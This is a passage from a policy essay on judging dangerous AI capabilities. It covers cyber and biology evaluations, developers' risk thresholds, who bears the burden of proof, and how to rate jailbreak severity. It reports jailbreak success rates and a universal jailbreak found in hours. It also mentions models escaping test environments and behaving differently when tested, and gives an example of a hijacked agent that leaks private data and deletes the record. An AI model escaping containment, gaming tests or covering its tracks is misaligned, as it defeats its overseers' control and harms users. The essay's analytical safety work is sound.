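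Amodei repeated his call for legislation at the end of November. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Still, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, require evaluations of advanced ones and create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

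## What tests of a model's abilities can prove

A regulator with the power to block dangerous models would first have to identify them, relying mainly on the kinds of test that developers and a few government bodies already run. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists at least ten tests that Anthropic used to assess the chemical and biological risks of Claude Opus 4. They range from written questions about bioweapons to a trial of whether the model helped people work out how to acquire them. It lists none for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so outsiders have no evidence from the developer about whether R1 poses these risks.

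### From written questions to trials with people

The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers difficult laboratory problems, the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists in 2025. A low score on such a test is reassuring if the testers elicited the model's best performance, but a high score is harder to interpret because people given good advice can still fail to carry it out.

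Testers can also give the model a realistic task, such as breaking into a practice computer network. In cybersecurity, this closely resembles a real attack, since a model can carry out most of an attack by itself. In biology, even a model that solves every problem on a screen has completed only part of the task, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

A controlled trial measures uplift directly by randomly assigning some people to use the model and others to use only the internet. Such trials are slow. The largest public one in a biology laboratory ended in August 2025, but its results did not come out until February 2026, when people were already using newer models.

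None of these tests shows how many people would attempt an attack or whether the police would catch them. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the think tank CSIS says an evaluator should state, among other things, which bottleneck the model removes, how much faster or easier the attack becomes, and which human and physical obstacles remain.

### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

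Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests the company had run over the previous month. Anthropic placed the model in a container with no internet access, together with a piece of software and its source code, and asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, picked out a possible flaw and ran the program to check. If it found one, it wrote a report with a demonstration attack. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file, and a final copy filtered out reports of trivial flaws.

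The team says this produced thousands of previously unknown flaws of high or critical severity, and that the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The flaws they describe are mostly memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't touch. The team concentrated on these partly because an automatic tool can confirm them when the program runs. They also sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that an older model, Opus 4.6, had found, and all were real. That partly answers Heidy Khlaaf's question about false positives, but only for flaws that the tool can confirm.

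People had checked far fewer of the reports. Anthropic hired security contractors to review the most severe ones before sending them to the software's maintainers, and the announcement gives results for 198. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if the remaining reports hold up equally well, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But the 198 were not a random sample, so the rest may not hold up as well.

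Outsiders couldn't check most of the findings either, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and publishing the others would have helped attackers. For some of the unpublished flaws, Anthropic released a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once the document is public, anyone can recompute the hash. A match will prove that Anthropic already had the finding in April, but not that the flaw is as serious as the company said.

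In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's testers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that their greatest concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into attacks and link these into a complete break-in, rather than the number of flaws. They give this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

Two tests compared Mythos Preview with older models on this ability. The first used flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

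In the second test, each model had one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. The team scored the worst crash the model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets, all fully patched.

A success rate of ten in 7,000 may be good enough for an attacker, who often needs only one way in and can keep running the model. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, cost about $10,000 and uncovered a 16-year-old flaw that human reviewers and automatic testing had missed, although the team thinks it would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that separates the users of a shared cloud computer, but could not write a working exploit for it.

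These results are good evidence that Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors at attacking software that people had already searched thoroughly. They are weaker evidence of what an unskilled criminal could do with it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. But engineers at an AI company are not typical novices, and the report is an anecdote with no comparison group. A real break-in also takes more than an exploit for one program.

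### The UK AISI's practice networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, which unlike Anthropic had no product to sell, tested Mythos Preview on whole break-ins. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, begins with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

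Each of those challenges tests a single skill, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that people would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish the attack on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in that network's ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

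Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. Solving Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

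Results like these go out of date quickly. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

The practice networks were easier to attack than many real ones. The institute gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, nobody was defending, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, an attacker who could make five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But on a well-run network, the first failure might alert the security team, who might then prevent a second attempt.

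The AI Security Institute therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered, and said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended ones. Many organisations have systems of the first kind. For them, the result supports Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous, even though the company may also have had commercial motives for making that claim.

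### Google's staged release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google took a similar approach to Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model when the company unveiled it on 30 September 2026. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a select group of trusted cyber defenders received it first. They got it through the Fairwind Program, which is for high-priority defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*).

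Schenck (2026) writes in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that other people had to wait until Google was convinced the model was robust enough. Paying software developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were to get access next. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google had not set a date for a general launch.

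Google cited Argon's discovery of a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide as evidence of the model's ability. One such discovery proves that a model can find a serious flaw in real software, but it doesn't show how many attempts the model needed or whether an older model would have found the flaw too. Anthropic had published success rates and comparisons with older models in April, which made its case for caution much easier to assess.

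Google arguably needed less evidence, because it was only deciding who should get the model first. If Argon was no better at hacking than its rivals, the public lost only a few weeks' use of it. A government that wanted to keep Argon off the market for a year would have needed more evidence than one flaw in hospital software.

### Trials with novices in biology

Two studies from February 2026 tested whether models from mid-2025 helped novices with biology, and their results seem at first to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people computer-based problems from eight test sets relevant to biosecurity. Some problems took up to 13 hours. People who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90% of participants reported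 little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

Expert scores were available for four of the test sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so that comparison is fair only if the novices had similar time limits. The participants knew which group they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. These flaws could inflate or shrink the effect, but they would have to be very large to produce a fourfold difference by themselves.

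In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, each person worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

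Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A larger share of that group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

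The two studies are fairly compatible, since Zhang and colleagues measured answers while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could work successfully with living cells and laboratory equipment. In the laboratory trial, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in a task that required design. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

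However, the laboratory trial cannot rule out substantial uplift, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. Even if ten of the 77 people with models had completed them, almost twice the rate of the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial also gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find. But it barred participants from asking anyone for help and ended after eight weeks, whereas a real attacker might have colleagues and more time.

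Developers had to make their decisions before either study came out. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with written questions, long virology tasks, expert red-teaming and its own trial of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a bioweapon (*System card*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues call the uplift in the planning trial notable. They also point out that earlier uplift studies were very small, some with 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the level of help it considered dangerous under its rules, and released the model with stronger safeguards.

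Hong and colleagues' results don't show that this was a mistake, because their trial tested laboratory work while Anthropic's tested planning. But the laboratory results are evidence against any claim made in 2025 that a chatbot could enable an average undergraduate to make a virus.

### How a test can mislead

A model can look safer than it is because the tester prompted it badly, stopped too soon or didn't connect it to useful tools. A determined attacker may do better. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting all they could from the models. In the UK AISI's tests on practice networks, performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

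A model's refusals can hide its abilities in the same way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore has the company test a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. This rule is sensible, but it means a pass is never final, because someone may find a better way to use the model after its release.

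A test can also overstate a model's ability if the model saw the questions and answers in training, because it can score well by remembering them. Carlini and colleagues looked for undiscovered flaws partly because a model can't remember a flaw that nobody has found. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, a model the company was preparing for release in August 2026, got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

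Even without cheating, a perfect score limits what a test can prove, because a stronger model could not score higher. Anthropic found that its existing tests were nearly too easy to measure Mythos Preview's abilities. The UK AISI expects practice networks without defences to become too easy as well, and plans to add active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

Even improved tests will differ from real targets. CSIS says that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and it thinks testers shouldn't try to after recent escapes from test environments. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

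These errors don't cancel out, and how much each matters depends on the result. If a model fails a test, weak prompting may be the reason, so the testers should try better prompts before they call it harmless. If it passes, they should check whether it had already seen the answers and whether a real target would have been harder. A good score on new, realistic problems is hard to attribute to either cause, so the previously undiscovered flaws that the models found are the best evidence in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports.

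### Where developers set their thresholds

Developers use capability thresholds to turn test scores into decisions. A threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger protection. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that names advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. But the Forum acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that thresholds for this risk can be hard to set and evaluate.

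OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Its 2025 framework defines them for weapons and cyberattacks as follows:

| Level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Safeguards before release |
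| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |

For biology, OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline keeps risk from building up unnoticed across releases, which Bengio and colleagues warn about. But a model can also cross the threshold by offering help that people can already get from a rival. Crossing it is therefore a reason for safeguards but does not show that withdrawing the model would prevent much harm. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as it says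 so publicly and stays more protective than that company.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, for misuse in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It sets others for AI that speeds up AI research. For cyberattacks, the company works with experts to estimate the cost of each step in past high-impact attacks, then considers how far a model could lower it, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. This comes closer to measuring uplift than a success rate on a practice network does, though it relies on the experts' estimates.

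Google also has an earlier alert threshold, which gives it time to prepare safeguards before it needs them. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reproduces Google's finding that this model had reached the alert threshold for cyber ability but not the critical level. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports a July 2026 interview in which Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that Google would not launch a model that reached a critical level without appropriate mitigations. She also said that no model had reached that level yet, but the interview was about biology.

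In 2025, Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that become stricter as models become more capable. Claude Opus 4 had the stronger safeguards of the third level, ASL-3. Under the policy, doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold was enough to trigger these safeguards.

Each of the three companies defines its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model has crossed one. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of the 2025 version, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it handles the level of assurance, meaning how sure OpenAI has to be. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,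 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework again.

### Shown to be dangerous, or not shown to be safe

How sure a developer has to be that a model is safe depends on who bears the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, the model stays available if those who want a restriction must prove the model dangerous, but it is held back if the developer must prove it safe before release.

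Hong and colleagues' trial could support opposite decisions, depending on what it is required to show. They estimated that people with models were 0.79 times as likely as people without them to complete the core tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If a regulator may restrict a model only when a trial shows that it helps novices at all, the regulator can't act, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. If a developer may release a model without extra safeguards only when a trial rules out a doubling of novices' success, the developer can't do so, because the interval extends past 2.

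Halving the uncertainty would take roughly four times as many participants, or about 600 people. They would have to work in laboratories for eight weeks, and the model might be obsolete by the time they finished.

OpenAI applied both standards to Astra within a month. On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI tightened security, extended monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the threshold. By then, experts had seen the model break out of a well-protected browser's sandbox and run commands on the host computer, and take full control of a well-protected operating system from an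 ordinary user's account.

Proof that Astra had a dangerous ability did not stop its release, because OpenAI judged that the model's safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first. The framework allows the release of a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards are strong enough.

The Astra case also showed that the promise to halt development is ambiguous. After its two-week pause in some training, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run, four days before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. If the promise applies only after proof, OpenAI seems to have kept it, because the new safeguards were in place by then. If doubt is enough, pausing only some of the work fell short of the halt the framework describes.

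A developer that accepts the burden of proof can meet it with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) outlines one for the risk of cyberattacks. The developer identifies the ways a model could cause serious harm and chooses a test task to represent each one. It then specifies how to run the tests and, if the model fails them, argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A critic can challenge any step, for instance by showing that a task was unlike a real attack or that the testers prompted the model badly.

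The developer of a model like Astra, which has the ability, can no longer make that argument and has to argue from safeguards instead. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases a goal and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

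Nobody can rule out every danger, so a workable rule has to specify how large a danger a developer must rule out, such as a doubling of novices' success, and how confident the developer must be. In June, officials placed the burden of proof on Anthropic without specifying either, so the company could not know what evidence would have been enough.

Who should bear the burden of proof depends on the consequences of the decision. When Anthropic could not rule out danger from Opus 4, it added safeguards, and people could still use the model. Doubt is enough to justify a measure like that. A mistaken ban or an irreversible release does more damage, so an authority that wants a long ban should have to show that the danger is real. A developer should have to show that the danger is small before it publishes a model's weights.

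## When a way past a model's safeguards is serious

A developer that releases a model with a dangerous ability relies on safeguards to keep that ability from most users, and someone will eventually find a way past them. In June, officials treated one such jailbreak as sufficient reason to cut off Fable 5. Whether a jailbreak justifies cutting off a model depends on what it unlocks, how many tasks it works on, and how easily someone who means harm could obtain and use it.

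### Why every safeguard has gaps

Developers train a safety classifier on examples of harmful and harmless requests, and it learns a boundary between them, much as an email filter learns to recognise spam. But people can word a request in endless ways, so the classifier has to generalise from those examples to nearly every request it reads. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, better training data can sharpen the boundary, but no model generalises perfectly. An attacker can therefore keep looking for a harmful request that the classifier permits. Anthropic points out that all ordinary software has flaws too, though it admits that those are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

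The advantage has moved back and forth between attackers and defenders, so a good result against older attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop newer ones. CNAS reports that in January 2026 testers made 198,000 attempts to break one of Anthropic's defences, over more than 1,700 hours, and found some narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. In February the UK AISI developed a stronger method of attack, and in April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

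Newer models still sometimes fail. In November, a single jailbreak attempt got help with chemical weapons 1.4% of the time from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time from Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, measured how much an attacker must spend to jailbreak a model reliably. In July it reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it had broken the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

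An official who knows only that a jailbreak exists can't distinguish a model that anyone with $300 can break from one that resisted a specialist team.

### Layers and the safety margin

Because any one safeguard will sometimes fail, developers combine several. Anthropic trains Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers check conversations as they happen, access controls limit who can use which version, and staff review past use for patterns of abuse. This review can't stop the first harmful answer, but it may catch an attacker who needs the model's help for weeks.

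Suppose three layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one request in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same wording gets past all of them, one in ten still gets through, the same as with a single layer. Real layers probably fall between these extremes, since developers may train them on similar examples. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the field as nascent and documents known limitations of the methods used by the Forum's members.

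Developers can also make a single layer stricter, as Anthropic does with its safety margin. The more probably harmless requests its classifiers block, the fewer harmful ones slip through. In a follow-up post in early July, Anthropic described four categories of cybersecurity request and how Fable 5's classifiers should treat each:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
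| High-risk dual use | Authorised attempts to break into a client's network, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

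In a hypothetical example, a classifier reads 10,000 requests about security, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, it blocks 90 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. The wide margin blocks nine more harmful requests and 800 more harmless ones, or about 89 harmless requests for each harmful one. That is worth it if the nine requests could have led to an epidemic, but not if they would have produced a nuisance that any other chatbot could have helped cause.

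A wide margin also increases the number of jailbreaks counted. The developer blocks requests inside the margin even though it considers them probably harmless, so a user who gets one through has bypassed a safeguard but probably obtained nothing dangerous. If officials counted jailbreaks without looking at the output, they would penalise the most cautious developers, who could improve their record by narrowing the margin. Anthropic had made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so it should have expected more bypasses of this kind.

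Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that after an update the biology classifier blocks many fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. Outsiders can now also compare developers on both kinds of error. On 1 December the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines four public tests with one of its own (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index rates how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a developer can't do well just by making its model refuse everything.

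### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how far they reach past the classifiers. A minor jailbreak gets into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguously harmful requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate because the attacker can do little else with it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. On 30 June, the company classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor.

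CNAS describes an early universal jailbreak for ChatGPT that worked on questions about hacking, weapons and sexual content. But a jailbreak can't give a model an ability it lacks, so a universal jailbreak of a weak model may matter less than a narrow one of a very capable model. A technique that worked only once would still be serious if it got the model to find an unknown flaw in software that every bank uses.

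People don't always agree on whether something is a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it through prompting alone. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. In ordinary software security, the two sides could at least have argued over a score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate how bad a flaw is, but AI developers had no equivalent.

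### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic's July post includes an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels, numbered from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. The three in between are low, medium and high. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

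To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low or zero score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output is at the level of a human expert or speeds experts up significantly, with severe consequences if misused |
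| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

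The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however famous or easy to use the jailbreak is. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level.

Heidy Khlaaf had asked in April about the rate of false positives. A high rate lowers the capability gain, because the attacker then needs an expert to pick out the real flaws.

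Judgement can raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it. The jailbreak might have produced one particularly dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even though the technique is narrow or unreliable. It might have no quick fix, or it might combine with other known jailbreaks into something significantly worse.

The rule makes it harder to argue for a lower rating after a bad result, and it also corrects one weakness of adding scores. A jailbreak that gives experts enormous help might get a low total because a trusted tester found it after months of work and kept it secret. An assessor can raise that level. But if a jailbreak that gives attackers only slight help gets a high total, as it could if it is public, works first time and covers many tasks, nobody may lower the level. For a safety scale, overrating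 a jailbreak is probably better than underrating one, though it could lead a developer's engineers to fix the wrong problem first.

The draft lets assessors raise a level when they think the rubric underestimates the real risk, but it also ends the scoring when there is no capability gain. It is less clear, then, whether assessors can raise a score of zero when a harmless result seems to have exposed a deeper weakness in the safeguards.

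### Two cases: Log4Shell and Amazon's finding

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a vast number of programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it that month and assumes that no other tool or model could. An attacker with the jailbreak then has a way into systems that nobody knows to protect, so the severity is high. In another version, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0.

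The model's output is the same in both versions, and a server that still runs the old software is as vulnerable as it was in 2021. But the attacker no longer needs the model, so closing the jailbreak would protect nobody. CVSS works differently because its base score describes the flaw itself, so Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10 that it received in 2021.

Amazon's finding would also score zero on the first axis, capability gain, if Anthropic's comparison tests are right, since even the small Haiku model could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The assessment would stop there, with a rating of CJS-0.

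Without those tests, the same finding looks worse. The technique worked on several flaws, so it had some breadth. It needed only a plain request, although the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts. It also became easier to discover within a week. On 11 June only Amazon, Anthropic and some officials seem to have known the technique, but after Moussouris described it, anyone who read the news could try it. Whether the finding counts as nothing or as something a developer ought to repair therefore depends on the comparison tests.

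They may not be enough to support a score of zero on the first axis, because that axis concerns how far the technique can take an attacker, and Anthropic tested only easy flaws. An assessor would also need the result of a harder test, like the one thezvi proposed in June.

Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. On 30 June it had described the finding as an intrusion into the safety margin, but the exploit demonstration was more serious than that by Anthropic's own categories. Yet the demonstration provided no capability gain. The categories depend on the kind of task, while capability gain depends on what else can do it, so officials who look only at the kind of task will find the jailbreak more alarming.

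The scale could not have settled what to do on Friday 12 June, because it cannot score a jailbreak until someone compares it with other models. But it could have shown officials which comparison to ask for, and they might have learned within days whether the finding was probably minor.

### Ten small steps

Capability gain depends on what attackers already have, and each new model adds to that. Comparing a model with what attackers already have is reasonable for a single decision, but over a series of releases it can hide a large increase in danger.

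Suppose an attack takes 100 days without AI, and each new model, once jailbroken, cuts the time by 10% compared with the previous model. Suppose also that regulators treat a jailbreak as serious if it saves at least 25% of the attacker's time.

| Release | Days the attack takes | Saving compared with the previous release | Saving compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 81 | 10% | 19% |
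| 3 | 73 | 10% | 27% |
| 5 | 59 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 35 | 10% | 65% |

If the regulators compare each release with the previous one, all ten pass, because none cuts the attack time by more than 10%. Yet the attack now takes about a third of the original time. If the regulators had compared each release with the starting point, the third would have crossed the limit.

The example assumes that defenders don't improve their systems. If they use the same models to repair them, the repairs may offset the help that the models give attackers, and the actual time needed for an attack might stay near 100 days. Log4Shell is less dangerous today than in 2021 partly because so many people have patched it. But defenders don't always keep up. For example, open-source projects were slow to repair the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

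A related problem arises when two competing companies release equally capable models in the same week and testers jailbreak both. Each company can say that its jailbreak offers attackers nothing new, because they could use the other company's model. Both jailbreaks then score zero, although together they have given attackers an ability they did not have before. To avoid this, an assessor would have to score the two jailbreaks together or exclude from the baseline any model awaiting a repair.

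A careless developer can also lower other developers' scores. Anything attackers can get from a model that can be jailbroken for under $300 is arguably already available to them, so a better-protected model of similar ability scores zero for providing the same thing. FAR.AI published its leaderboard alongside a proposed minimum standard for safeguards, built entirely from defences that some developers already use. If every developer met that standard, fewer jailbroken models would count towards the baseline.

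The same comparison is built into Fable 5's classifiers. They are supposed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find and to be more lenient about other searches. As rival models improve, tasks will move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, and Anthropic can allow more of them without changing its policy. This is good for defenders, who would otherwise have to do without help that attackers can get elsewhere. It also makes Fable 5's limits depend partly on what the least restrictive company with a comparable model allows.

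A fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools that OpenAI uses for biology, prevents this drift, but almost any jailbreak of a modern model, including one that finds Log4Shell, would always score highly against 2021 tools. When nearly everything is critical, the scale no longer helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that thresholds for cyber ability are hard to fix because what is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice later. Its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question that might benefit from common practice across the industry.

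The two baselines inform different decisions. A comparison with today's tools shows whether closing a jailbreak or withdrawing a model would take anything away from attackers. A comparison with a fixed date shows how much danger AI has added in total, and so whether every developer needs stronger safeguards or hospitals and power companies need help with their defences. A developer could report both, which for the ten releases above would be savings of 10% and 65%. The 65% figure would give a regulator a reason to act on the whole industry, even though withdrawing the tenth model alone would achieve little.

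Anthropic's draft may allow an assessor to account for accumulated danger, because it lets them raise a level when the rubric understates the real risk. The draft doesn't list accumulated danger as a reason to do so, but its list is open-ended.

Other scales avoid the comparison. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action that an AI agent took after an attacker tampered with its instructions, regardless of what other agents could do. At level 0, the agent does only what its user wanted or refuses the attacker's instruction. At level 6, it might send private content to an outside address and then delete the record of doing so. In the paper's tests, no attack on one defence succeeded by the usual measure, but the defence still let through an action that went beyond what the user's task allowed. Such a scale suits agents that act on their own better than it suits a jailbreak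 like Amazon's, where the harm depends on what a person does with the answer.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, would have government agencies set hazard levels for models, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs. Each level would require specific safeguards. A developer could then no longer excuse its model by pointing to a rival's, but the levels would need updating as defences improved.

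### Who wrote the scale and who uses it

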